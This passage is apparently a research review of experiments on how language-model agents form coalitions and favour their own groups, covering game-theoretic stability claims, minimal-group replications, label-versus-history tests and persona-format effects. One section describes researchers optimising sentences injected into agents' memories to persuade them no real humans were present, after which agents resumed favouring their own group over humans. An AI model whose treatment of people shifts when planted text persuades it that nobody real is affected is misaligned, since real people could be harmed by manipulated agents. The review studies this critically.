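In the structured protocol, called Coalition-of-Thought, the agent lists the members' skills, looks for complementary strengths, estimates how well each team would do, weighs the burden of coordination and then states a preference. When these steps were added one at a time to the plain question, the step on complementary strengths raised stability by 9.5 percentage points and the step on coordination raised it by 3.4.

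With the protocol, the stability rate also varied with the underlying model. It was 81.2 per cent when all the agents ran on Claude, 78.5 per cent with GPT-4 and 62.3 per cent with Llama. Stability fell as the number of agents rose, from 82.3 per cent with four to 57.2 per cent with ten. The runs with ten agents took 28.3 rounds on average, close to the limit of 30, so the limit may explain part of that fall.

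*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, gives the same rates of 41.8, 58.4 and 73.2 per cent, but for a set of games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. At least one of these descriptions is wrong, unless two different experiments happened to produce identical figures. The thesis also gives a different lower bound on the probability of stability, 1 − nε − η, where n is the number of agents, ε is now the probability that an agent makes a poor choice within its planning range, and η covers cases that need more foresight than the agent has. With the thesis's own ε of 0.157 for GPT-4, the bound is negative for seven or more agents, so it guarantees nothing for the games with 8 or 16.

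### What the formula predicts for these six agents

The paper's skill scores can be put into its payoff formula. The strongest agent, a copy of GPT-4, scored 0.68 in mathematics, 0.73 in factual knowledge and 0.76 in logic. If the three subjects count equally, its average is 0.72, and its payoff for working alone is 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57. The table compares the weakest agent working alone with the best teams available.

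| Team | Average skill | Cost | Value | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest agent alone | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Best pair | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Best team of three | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Best team of four | 0.76 | 0.91 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

Even a pair with perfect scores in every subject would give each member only 0.32, so every agent does best alone. Each member of any team would gain by leaving, and when all six agents are alone, none would gain by joining another. The only Nash-stable division is therefore the one with no coalitions. It is also core-stable, because every agent already has its favourite outcome.

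Giving the subjects different weights does not change this. A pair splits its value in two and costs more per head than a single agent, so an agent would gain from pairing only if its partner more than doubled its skill. The largest improvement from a partner in any subject is about a quarter, from 0.65 to 0.81 in factual knowledge. For the same reason, the result holds for every cost setting that Guo, Wu and Yiu tried.

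Unreliable preferences do not explain the teams either. With equal weights, each agent gets at least 0.33 more alone than in its best pair. The highest estimate of ε was 0.22, so by the paper's own account the agents should notice this difference. The smallest payoff difference of 0.082 is also hard to reconcile with the skill table. The strongest GPT-4 agent would get 0.190 in a pair with one of the Claude agents and 0.185 with the other, a difference of 0.005.

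Yet the agents did form teams. With the structured protocol, they ended up in 2.8 teams on average (counting an agent alone as a team of one), whereas the all-alone division has six. With that average, at most 36 per cent of runs could have ended with everyone alone, and only if all the rest ended with a single team. So at least half of the runs reported as stable were not stable by the paper's own formula. The 28.3 per cent stability rate reported for random assignment is just as odd. Six agents can be divided into teams in 203 ways, so if each is equally likely, a random division would be the stable one about 0.5 per cent of the time.

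### What the stability rate measures

The authors tested for stability by asking every agent, at the end of each run, whether it would prefer each of the other teams, or being alone, to its present team. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer. If no agent wanted to move, they counted the division as Nash-stable. The 73.2 per cent is therefore the share of runs in which all the agents said they would stay, and does not measure how often they gained by staying.

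An agent that always answered "stay" would be perfectly consistent, and a group of such agents would count as stable however they were divided into coalitions. This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that stability depends more on consistency than on good judgement. Stability rises almost exactly in line with consistency across the five conditions with consistency scores, but both measures come from the agents' answers to the same kind of question.

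The agents also had little chance of following the formula. The full prompt, in the paper's appendix, lists the agent's own scores and each team's best score in every subject. It includes an instruction to assess the communication overhead, but not the formula for calculating it. It also includes an instruction to look for strengths and gaps in each team's skills, which is a reason to want teammates. In one run that the authors present as stable, a GPT-4 agent working alone joined another GPT-4 agent and a Claude agent. It said that its mathematics complemented their factual knowledge, and that the team's combined skill would be 0.83, against its own 0.72. By the skill table, the team's average would be 0.74, and the agent's payoff would fall from 0.57 to 0.04.

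The move may have been reasonable, since accuracy was higher with the structured protocol than with the plain question, and a model trained to be helpful may well prioritise correct answers over its share of an abstract payoff. But in that case the payoffs did not produce the teams. The prompt's wording and the models' own tendency towards teamwork are more likely causes, and the experiment does not separate them.

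The test also can't show whether agents would form teams unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly about coalitions in every round. All three models date from 2024. Guo, Wu and Yiu expect newer ones to be more consistent and therefore more stable, but a model that worked out the payoffs correctly would leave its team.

A direct test would be to tell the agents the formula and then calculate, for each final division, whether any agent could have gained by moving. Woeginger cites a proof by Ballester that deciding whether a stable division exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large game. With six agents, however, an ordinary program can check all 203 divisions almost instantly.

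## Experiments with group labels and shared history

Guo, Wu and Yiu's agents could justify their choice of team by pointing to its members' skills. Social psychologists remove such reasons by sorting people into meaningless groups and observing whether the members favour each other. With language models, the same experiment can separate the group label in an agent's prompt from the agents' shared history as possible sources of a coalition.

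### Tajfel's experiments on people

The psychologist Henri Tajfel presented the idea in 1970 in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, in Scientific American. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes how Tajfel and his colleagues asked participants aged 14 and 15 to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then privately told each participant their group, such as the overestimators or the Klee group. The groups supposedly reflected the participants' answers, but the researchers had assigned them at random. Each participant then divided money between anonymous others by choosing from a table of paired payments. Participants consistently favoured their own group, even when another choice would have paid the two recipients more in total.

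The effect has held up fairly well. A 2025 study found it in all 20 countries it covered, though its size varied. A 2017 review of four decades of experiments found that people discriminate more when they believe they chose their group or share its fate, and less when researchers first emphasise equality.

Psychologists disagree about why people favour their own group. One explanation is that people identify with a group as soon as they belong to it. Another is that they expect fellow members to return the favour, since in Tajfel's design everyone who gave money also received it. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes a test by Yamagishi and colleagues in which people favoured their group when their own payment depended on what others gave them, but not when they received a fixed amount. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction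 Paradigm* cites an experiment by Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn in which favouritism stopped once the researchers told participants that the other group had been favouring them.

### From people to language models

In an early study, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are", and found patterns of group bias similar to those in people (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2025). Later researchers had agents divide points or choose how to treat each other, which is closer to Tajfel's design. Most kept his arbitrary labels, but *Truth or Tribe* (2026) defined groups by how similar the agents' role descriptions were.

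Tajfel's experiment is probably in a language model's training data, so the model may just reproduce the known result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, therefore varied whether the prompt named the study or presented it as a routine task, and whether the groups were Klee and Kandinsky or had nonsense names assigned by a coin flip. When the prompt named the study, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, showed modest favouritism. Among agents with no role description or an agreeable one, favouritism was 0.22 to 0.25 of the available points with the Klee and Kandinsky groups, and 0.13 to 0.15 with the invented groups. The figure for people is about 0.35.

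When the prompt named the study, used the familiar groups and gave no role description, the model refused to divide the points in 23.8 per cent of trials. Adding one sentence about the agent's personality cut refusals to about 2 per cent, whether the sentence described an agreeable person or a sceptical one. Bose could calculate favouritism only from the replies that did divide the points, so comparisons between conditions are unreliable. The program at first counted refusals as formatting errors, because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones.

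To study how favouritism develops, which a single allocation can't show, Lee (2026) ran 360 simulations of 500 turns each in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*. Each simulation had 20 agents, half labelled Kappa and half Tilon. On each turn, one agent could compliment a randomly selected other, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticise it, pass on gossip or stay neutral. The program tracked how much each agent trusted every other on a scale from 0 to 1. A compliment added 0.15, for example, and criticism subtracted 0.15. The program accepted an alliance offer automatically if the recipient's trust was above 0.55, so alliances did not depend on the recipient's reply.

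All six small open models showed a bias when the labels were visible, and none did when they were hidden. With visible labels, agents ended up trusting their own group more by 0.014 to 0.100. They mostly gave members of their own group more compliments or cooperation and treated outsiders neutrally, without criticising them more often, so counting actions without tracking who received them would miss the bias. The bias did not increase in any model when Lee rationed cooperation and alliance offers, although psychologists have found that competition for resources worsens hostility between human groups.

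Some of the growth in the gap came from the program, because every prompt listed the agent's current trust scores and an early difference could influence later choices. The labels also stayed visible throughout, so it is impossible to tell how much of the final gap came from the label and how much from the history.

### Humans as the outgroup

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, asked whether agents would favour each other over people. They used 64 agents running on gpt-4o-mini, each given the role of a boarding-school student. Each agent divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, column 1 gives 18 points to the first student and 6 to the second, column 7 gives 12 to each, and column 13 roughly reverses column 1. When only one of the two students belonged to the agent's own group, that student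 was always listed first, so an average column choice below 7 indicates favouritism.

The researchers used three tables that differed in how much the outsider lost for each point that the agent's own group gained.

| Average column chosen for a mixed pair | Outsider loses about 2 | Outsider loses 1 | Outsider loses about ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups are students | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Other group described as human | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
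| The same, with a notice in the role description | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| The same, with sentences added to memory | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
| Notice and added sentences | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |
| Notice and added sentences, with a filter | 6.89 | 6.96 | 6.70 |

Agents chose about column 7 when both recipients came from the same group, but favoured their own group when the recipients came from different groups. One agent explained that it had chosen column 1 to support its "classmate in Group A", who received 19 points while the other student lost 14. It was choosing from the last of the three tables, where favouritism was strongest. In that table, the recipients' points add up to 5 in column 1 and −4 in column 7, so favouring one recipient also raises the total. This gave agents a second reason to favour one recipient, although they did not do so when both came from the same group.

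The favouritism disappeared when Wang and colleagues told agents that everyone in the other group was human. They then tried two ways of weakening that belief. One was to add a notice to the role description that the study was fully simulated, that no real humans were taking part and that any mention of humans was "scenario framing". The other was to append a sentence to every note that an agent wrote in its memory, for instance that the trials looked more like a scripted study than a live interaction. To find effective sentences, a program repeatedly tested candidates, asked the agent how likely it was that a real person was present, and favoured the sentences that lowered the answer. Sentences that had not been optimised in this way also worked, but less well.

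The notice alone had a small effect, moving choices by 0.4 to 1.3 columns compared with pairs from the same group. The paper reports these differences as significant at the 1 per cent level. Its standard errors are too large for that if the samples are independent, but a paired test could still reach that level because the same agents made all the choices. The sentences in memory had a much larger effect in two of the three tables. When a filter put a neutral note in place of unverified claims about who was human, choices moved back close to column 7.

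The agents treated the others fairly while they accepted that those others were human, so these results do not show that agents turn against people. They began to favour their own group again after reading that nobody real was involved, which was true because the researchers had simulated every participant. This gave the agents a reason to think that their choices harmed no one. The practical risk is that somebody could convince an agent of the same thing when real people are affected.

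### Separating the label from the history

Chen designed an experiment that measures the effects of group labels and shared history separately. In the basic version, eight agents belong to two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. The program reshuffles the names for every run so that none acquires a meaning. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider, and the program records the result in the logs of the agents involved. By the end, each log has about thirty entries showing who gave what to whom and which group they were in.

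Each agent then makes a series of one-shot choices between two candidates. Every choice is a separate call to the model with no memory of the other choices. The conditions come in pairs that differ in only one respect, such as whether the prompt includes the log or the group labels. This gives two measures:

cue effect = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither

history effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels alone

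Chen measured both in two versions of the game. The agent must hand out all ten points in the first version, but can keep points for itself in the second.

On gpt-4.1-mini, the group label adds 6.23 points of favouritism when giving is free, roughly an eight-to-two split, but only 1.84 when giving is costly. Shared history adds 3.77 points when giving is costly but only 0.42 when it is free, where the true effect may be zero (95 per cent interval −0.86 to 1.69). Label and history together produce similar favouritism in both versions, 6.65 points when giving is free and 5.61 when it is costly, but the label's share of that total falls from 94 per cent to 33 per cent when giving is costly.

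The prompt for free giving included the sentence "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." Removing the second half cut the share of choices that gave all ten points to one candidate from over half to a quarter. With the option to keep points, the share fell to zero. People in the Yamagishi experiment stopped favouring their group when they had nothing to gain from others, but the label affected agents most in that situation. This supports Chen's view that a model tends to act out its group membership when its choice doesn't affect what it receives.

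Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Cue effect, free | History effect, free | Cue effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| gpt-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
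| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

With costly giving, shared history increased favouritism on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect grew with the number of rounds and then levelled off, which took only two rounds on gpt-5.6-terra. It also extended to two newcomers who had group labels but no record. For gpt-4.1-mini, the effect towards them was 3.49 points, nearly as large as towards agents it had played with.

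Chen rightly treats each run as one observation, so each figure in the table is based on only eight observations, and some other tests have as few as four. Effects of several points are clear in samples this small, but small differences between models are not. Because one company trained all fifteen OpenAI models, their results are not fifteen independent confirmations.

Part of the effect of a shared history may come from agents giving away more points overall. Without a history, agents on most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, but with one they kept at most 2.8. An agent that gives away more points can produce a bigger gap between the two candidates without giving its own group a larger share. Agents on gpt-4.1-mini, however, also became more partial. When they saw only labels, they kept about four points, and roughly two-thirds of what they gave away would have gone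 to their own group. With a history, that share would have been between 78 and 89 per cent.

Prompt wording is a more serious problem for the smaller models. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 for gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 for gpt-4o. On nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points in all four wordings Chen tried, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those nine. The cue effect stayed small in every wording as long as giving was costly.

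### Aliases and scripted histories

After ten rounds, agents often favour members of their group even when the group labels are hidden. The log still links a name such as A7 to the Blue team, so an agent may be recognising A7 rather than showing a lasting group bias, as other researchers had concluded. To test this, Chen gave the same two candidates new random names and left the log unchanged. With the labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and from 6.58 points to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. With the labels visible, the new names made little difference on most models. Agents were therefore using either a known name or a visible label to decide whom to favour.

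Chen then replaced the ten rounds of play with four scripted histories. In the first, each group favoured itself; in the second, everyone split their points evenly; and in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, both groups favoured their own members overall, but the member of the agent's group whom it would later judge had always given it 0 to 2 points, while the outsider had given it 8 to 10. The table shows the favouritism that followed each script when giving was costly and labels were hidden.

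| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
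| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

On every model, favouritism was near zero after the even history and negative after the reversed one. This suggests that the agents had not acquired a group identity. If they had, they should have kept some preference for their own group after the even history, and they should certainly not have favoured the other group because their own had done so. In Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn's experiment, people in a comparable situation stopped favouring their own group, but the agents went further and favoured the other one. The reversal also makes it unlikely that the agents were reciting Tajfel's result, since they would then have favoured their own group whatever the log contained.

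Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed, use the label to extend it to strangers, and disregard the label when they know enough about an individual. In the test of a stingy member of the agent's own group against a generous outsider, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the outsider, and the four smallest favoured the member. When Chen made the labels visible in this test, gpt-4.1 moved from −1.6 to about 0.5, so a label can still influence an agent that knows an individual's record.

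Reciprocity could explain some of this. When each group favours itself, members of an agent's group have been generous to that agent, so it may be returning that generosity. But reciprocity does not explain why agents favour strangers who have their own group's label. Nor does it explain why favouritism on gpt-4.1 was still 5.36 points when Chen showed agents only their own past allocations, compared with 6.42 after the full history. These agents had no record of what anyone had given them and seem to have continued the pattern in their own logs. For a language model, continuing a pattern may be a better description of this behaviour than conformity to a group norm.

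### Models that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra seemed to have no group preference when it played the ten rounds itself. It started every game by splitting the points evenly, so its log contained only even splits, and it continued to split evenly. But after a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.61 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly.

In most other models, the label slightly biases agents' first choices towards their own group, before any history exists. Those choices go into the log, and later choices follow the log. The label can therefore start favouritism that interaction makes much larger, so a small effect from the label alone does not mean that the label is unimportant.

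Astra's favouritism was 0.23 points when it saw only its own past allocations and 4.96 when it saw only other agents' allocations. Chen calls Astra a pure conformist, but the other agents' allocations included points given to Astra, so it could also have been returning favours.

Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour fits the conformity account less well. It followed its group when the group favoured the other side, but hardly at all when the group favoured itself. It also repaid a generous outsider. Chen concludes that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, so the underlying model influences behaviour separately from both label and history.

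### Betrayal, repair and paid exit

If agents respond to what their group does, bad treatment by the group should weaken their loyalty. Chen tested this by adding five scripted rounds after the first ten. In one version, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it while the others went along. In another, the opposing group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. These groups had formed when giving took nothing from the giver, a condition in which many models strongly favour their own side from the start. The loyalty that the script disrupted may therefore have been stronger than it would have been if agents had given from their own resources.

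Agents rated how strongly they identified with each group from 1 to 7. After betrayal by their own group, the gap between the two ratings dropped by 3 to 9 points and became negative on every OpenAI model, meaning agents identified more with the other group than with their own. On 12 of the 15 models, agents also gave much less to group members other than the two attackers. On most models they kept eight or nine of their ten points for themselves and did not give more to the other group, so betrayal broke up their coalition but did not lead them to form a new one.

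In some runs, Chen also added a neutral third group and let agents give up three of their ten points to change groups. On 13 of the 15 models, no agent did so after ordinary rounds. After betrayal by their own group, 92 to 100 per cent of agents did so on 14 of the 15. After attacks by the opposing group, agents running on gpt-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra never said that they would leave, but all of them left when they had the chance, so a survey of their intentions would not have predicted their behaviour. Most of the agents that left joined the neutral group.

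Chen then tried three ways to repair a betrayal: the attackers apologised, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The table gives the results fifteen rounds after the attacks ended.

| Response to the betrayal | Identification, gpt-4.1 | Identification, gpt-5.6-terra | Favouritism, gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.1 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| Apology | −0.9 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
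| Points returned | −0.9 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| Public reprimand | 0.3 | 1.6 | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and also repaired identification on the three Claude models. On the stronger models, victims still gave the attackers almost nothing. Chen sees the reprimand as a signal of the group's norm, as the conformity account predicts. But the reprimand also improves the record of the members who had gone along with the attacks, whereas an apology from the two attackers does not. Agents that judged each member individually would respond the same way, so this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

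### When one member cheats or shares

Chen's account also predicts that a single member's conduct matters less than a pattern across the group. In another set of scripts, a member of the agent's group was caught cheating. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, almost every agent gave up a point to disavow the cheat, who then received nothing. Favouritism towards the other members changed by less than a point on 14 models. People often judge a cheat from their own group more harshly than one from outside, which psychologists call the black-sheep effect. Agents on o3 and several smaller models instead gave the cheat from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than one from outside.

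Chen predicted that agents would become more generous to their group after seeing a member win a tournament and share the prize with it. This prediction failed, as what agents gave to other members changed by no more than 0.15 points on every model except the two smallest. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm only from repeated behaviour, while a single act affects one member's reputation. This is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result. A script in which members repeatedly share prizes would test it directly.

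### Offers and invitations to change group

In the last set of experiments, Chen divided twelve agents into rich, middle and poor groups and showed everyone's wealth. After ten rounds, each agent could move to another group for free and keep its wealth. The agents mostly stayed, although social identity theory, which Tajfel developed with John Turner, predicts that people will move to a higher-status group when they can. Across 2,304 offers, agents on eight models never moved, and on six others at most 10 per cent did. Agents that stayed usually gave the reason that members of their group had supported them.

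An invitation from the richest other group changed the result on some models. All the agents on gpt-4o-mini accepted it, as did 93 per cent on gpt-4o and about half on gpt-4.1-mini. On six stronger models, no more than 3 per cent accepted, and the Claude models also almost always declined. The weaker models may tend to accept suggestions, as Isabella did in Smallville. If so, a coalition that begins with an invitation is weak evidence that its members wanted to join.

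On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents that changed groups favoured a stranger from their new group over one from their old group. But on gpt-5.6-terra, o4-mini and gpt-5.2, 79 to 89 per cent of these agents said they still preferred their old group, even though they gave more to strangers from the new one.

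## Experiments that change the role description, the model or the group size

Chen's agents knew little about themselves beyond the name of their group. Most simulations give each agent a fuller role, and the researcher also chooses how to word that role, which model runs the agent and how many other agents it meets. Several recent experiments keep the scenario the same and change one of these choices, which helps show how much each one affects who sides with whom.

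### Choosing between a similar and a dissimilar peer

In *Truth or Tribe*, an agent answers a question after hearing from two peers, one with a role description like its own and one with a different description. The researchers took their base descriptions from a public set of more than a million invented Americans. A language model wrote six variants of each, with similarity scores ranging from 1 ("almost same") to 0 ("completely unrelated"). Peers with variants that scored 0.6 or more counted as similar, and the rest as dissimilar.

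In a sample prompt, the agent is a 35-year-old software engineer who values logical reasoning. A 34-year-old data scientist tells it that the capital of France is London, and a 28-year-old artist says it is Paris. The agent must answer without reasoning or explanation.

Each agent first answered alone, then saw the peers' answers in random order and answered again. To isolate the peers' influence, the researchers counted only agents that had been right the first time. In the basic test both peers were wrong, but in different ways, and the measure of favouritism was

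Tribe Coefficient = share adopting the similar peer's wrong answer − share adopting the dissimilar peer's wrong answer

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the coefficient for GPT-4o was 4.3 percentage points when the peers' similarity scores differed by 0.2, and 20.8 points when they differed by 1. For the small model Qwen3-8B, it rose from zero to 35.5 points.

In other trials, one of the two peers was right. The table shows how often agents gave the correct final answer on MMLU-Pro when one peer was almost identical to the agent and the other was completely unrelated.

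| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o gained 34 points when a similar peer was correct, but only 5 when a dissimilar peer was correct. DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from a correct dissimilar peer. When the similarity scores differed by only 0.2, GPT-4o did about equally well whichever peer was right.

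Favouritism fell close to zero when the researchers hid the peers' role descriptions, so the descriptions were causing it. But the agents may have been judging expertise rather than showing loyalty, as when an engineer trusts a data scientist over an artist "who values creativity and intuitive understanding". Separating the results by occupation would show how much of the preference comes from expertise, because an agent in the role of an artist would have more in common with another artist but more reason to trust the data scientist on a technical question. Favouritism was also strongest in the subjects where GPT-4o did worst alone (a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects), which is where an agent has most reason to look for a reliable source.

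The ban on reasoning probably increased favouritism, since an agent that can't work through the question has little basis for judging an answer except who gave it. Adding one instruction to judge answers only on their factual correctness reduced favouritism more than two longer procedures did.

One variant, with four peers, comes closer to a coalition. GPT-4o was more easily misled by wrong answers from similar peers than from dissimilar ones, even when a single similar peer was outnumbered by three dissimilar ones. But the agent only picks an answer, without giving up anything for its peer or acting against anyone, and according to the paper, the design doesn't capture how coalitions form.

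### Changing gender, race and occupation

In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) kept the agents' opening statements the same and changed only their assigned roles. In some trials, two agents began with opposing answers to a science question; in others, one agent tried to change the other's mind about a political or ethical claim. Each role was a single phrase giving a gender or a race, with an instruction to mirror that person's knowledge and abilities.

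In the persuasion task, agents yielded more often to a partner with the same role. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, they yielded 46.0 per cent of the time when both had the same race and 33.7 per cent of the time across all pairs. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69.8 and 64.0 per cent. On the science questions, the differences were mostly small, and for race on Gemini the direction reversed, with 58.0 per cent for matching pairs and 60.5 per cent overall.

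Agents also accepted arguments from some roles more often than from others, regardless of their own role. A GPT-4o agent with no assigned role accepted a White persuader's arguments 66.4 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 79 per cent for persuaders of other races. After five rounds, Black agents on GPT-4o and Gemini had persuaded White agents nearly 10 percentage points more often than White agents had persuaded Black agents. On Gemini, that gap reached 27 points as Li and colleagues added persuaders.

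If a simulated debate set a White bloc against a Black one, most of the agents who switched sides would therefore switch in the same direction, even if both sides had equally good arguments. A researcher who ran the debate only once, without swapping the roles, could easily attribute the result to the winning side's arguments.

Roles that come with interests can have a larger effect. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice, such as whether to pollute or whether to regulate, without seeing the others' choices. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs were such that if all four took the polluting side, none could gain by changing its choice alone. In the other 41, the same was true of the green side.

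Agents given descriptions of their roles' motives almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when they were also shown the full table of payoffs. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs, two Qwen models reached that outcome in 65 to 90 per cent of the runs where it was stable. The Llama and Mistral models did not reach it under any condition.

In the scenarios that favoured the green side, removing the role descriptions cut the larger Qwen model's success at finding a stable outcome from 96.1 to 16.6 per cent, so the Qwen agents did not simply follow the payoffs once their roles were gone. Agents without role descriptions were also told to act strategically, and the models may have read this as a reason to be selfish.

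The agents' choices are not clear evidence of a coalition, even though the industrialist sided with the activist to protect the environment at the expense of its own profits. The four agents never communicated, and when all of them chose the green side, nobody was left outside the group. The descriptions they had read also gave them reasons to make these choices.

### Similarity over a longer run

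Agents that have time to talk rely much less on similar role descriptions. In the 50-agent worlds that Alisch and colleagues ran, most pairs that made contact soon stopped talking. Only about 4 per cent of them became lasting pairs, meaning they stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Similar role descriptions only weakly predicted which pairs would last, and similar personality scores did not predict it.

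A pair's first interactions better predicted whether it would last. The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate which emotions and traits each agent was expressing. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong traits in their first two hours were 1.3 times as likely as average to last, and the figure for emotions was 1.24. These differences are modest, and including them did not improve predictions based on how much the pair talked.

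The weak effect of similarity here doesn't contradict *Truth or Tribe*, whose agents had only a one-line description of each peer to go on.

Alisch and colleagues also tested the effects of role and history directly by transplanting either the role description or the memories of one agent into another. Across twenty pairs of agents, each kind of transplant moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's, with memories moving it slightly further. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, probably because agents write their memories in character, so the memories contain part of the role.

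The number of alliances that form in a simulation can also depend on where the role descriptions come from. Descriptions from one alternative collection produced larger cliques and more lasting pairs than the original set, while two other collections made little difference.

### The same role in another format

The experiments so far compared different roles. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept the role the same and changed the layout of its description. The agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

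The assigned role was a strategic player who tries to maximise its long-term payoff, studies its opponent for patterns to exploit and adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage. One version described this role in two sentences, another in a bulleted list and a third in a small table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated in 98.2 per cent of their moves with the sentences, 23.0 per cent with the list and 97 per cent with the table.

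The versions differ somewhat in wording, as the list drops the opening "You are a strategic participant" and ends with a separate line about being competitive. But nearly all of the table's phrases also appear in the list, so wording alone can't explain the drop on GPT-5.2. A researcher who tried only one format could have reported either stable cooperation or a breakdown of trust between rational agents, depending on which one they used.

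Other changes in presentation had smaller effects. Describing the choices in moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points, and changing how the prompt showed past rounds shifted it by at most 6 points.

### When interaction enlarges or shrinks a difference

A change of format might matter more when both players are language models, because each reacts to the other. To measure this, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one, called tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. The measure is

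A = S(LLM) − S(fixed)

where S(LLM) is the size of the change in cooperation when two agents on the same model play each other, and S(fixed) is the average size of the change against the four programs. A positive A means that interaction amplifies the effect of the format, and a negative A means that it attenuates it. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Model | List instead of sentences: fixed | Two agents | A | Table instead of sentences: fixed | Two agents | A |
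|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | +48 | 59 | 1 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | +46 | 43 | 14 | −29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | +29 | 7 | 36 | +29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | −9 | 6 | 8 | +2 |

With the list, interaction amplified the effect on three models but nearly erased it on DeepSeek. This reversal is probably not peculiar to DeepSeek, because on GPT-5.2 and Claude interaction strongly amplified the effect with the list but strongly attenuated it when the new format was a table (right-hand columns).

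This is probably because two agents that respond to each other tend to settle into a pattern. If the list makes each agent slightly quicker to defect, one defection can provoke another until cooperation collapses. The table greatly changed how GPT-5.2 behaved against the programs, but two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated almost throughout in either format. Testing one agent at a time could therefore miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

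The size of A also depends on which opponent programs are used. Three of the four never react to the agent's actions, and a more responsive set might give quite different values.

### Who replies to whom in a network of 100

The second experiment by Ye and colleagues is more relevant to groups than the first, because two players can't form a coalition against an outsider. They placed 100 agents in a fixed social network for 15 rounds and gave each a permanent opinion on AI regulation, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. Active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. One version of the agents' profiles was a bulleted list that gave the opinion as a number from −2 to 2, with a key explaining the numbers. The other was a short paragraph that gave the opinion in words.

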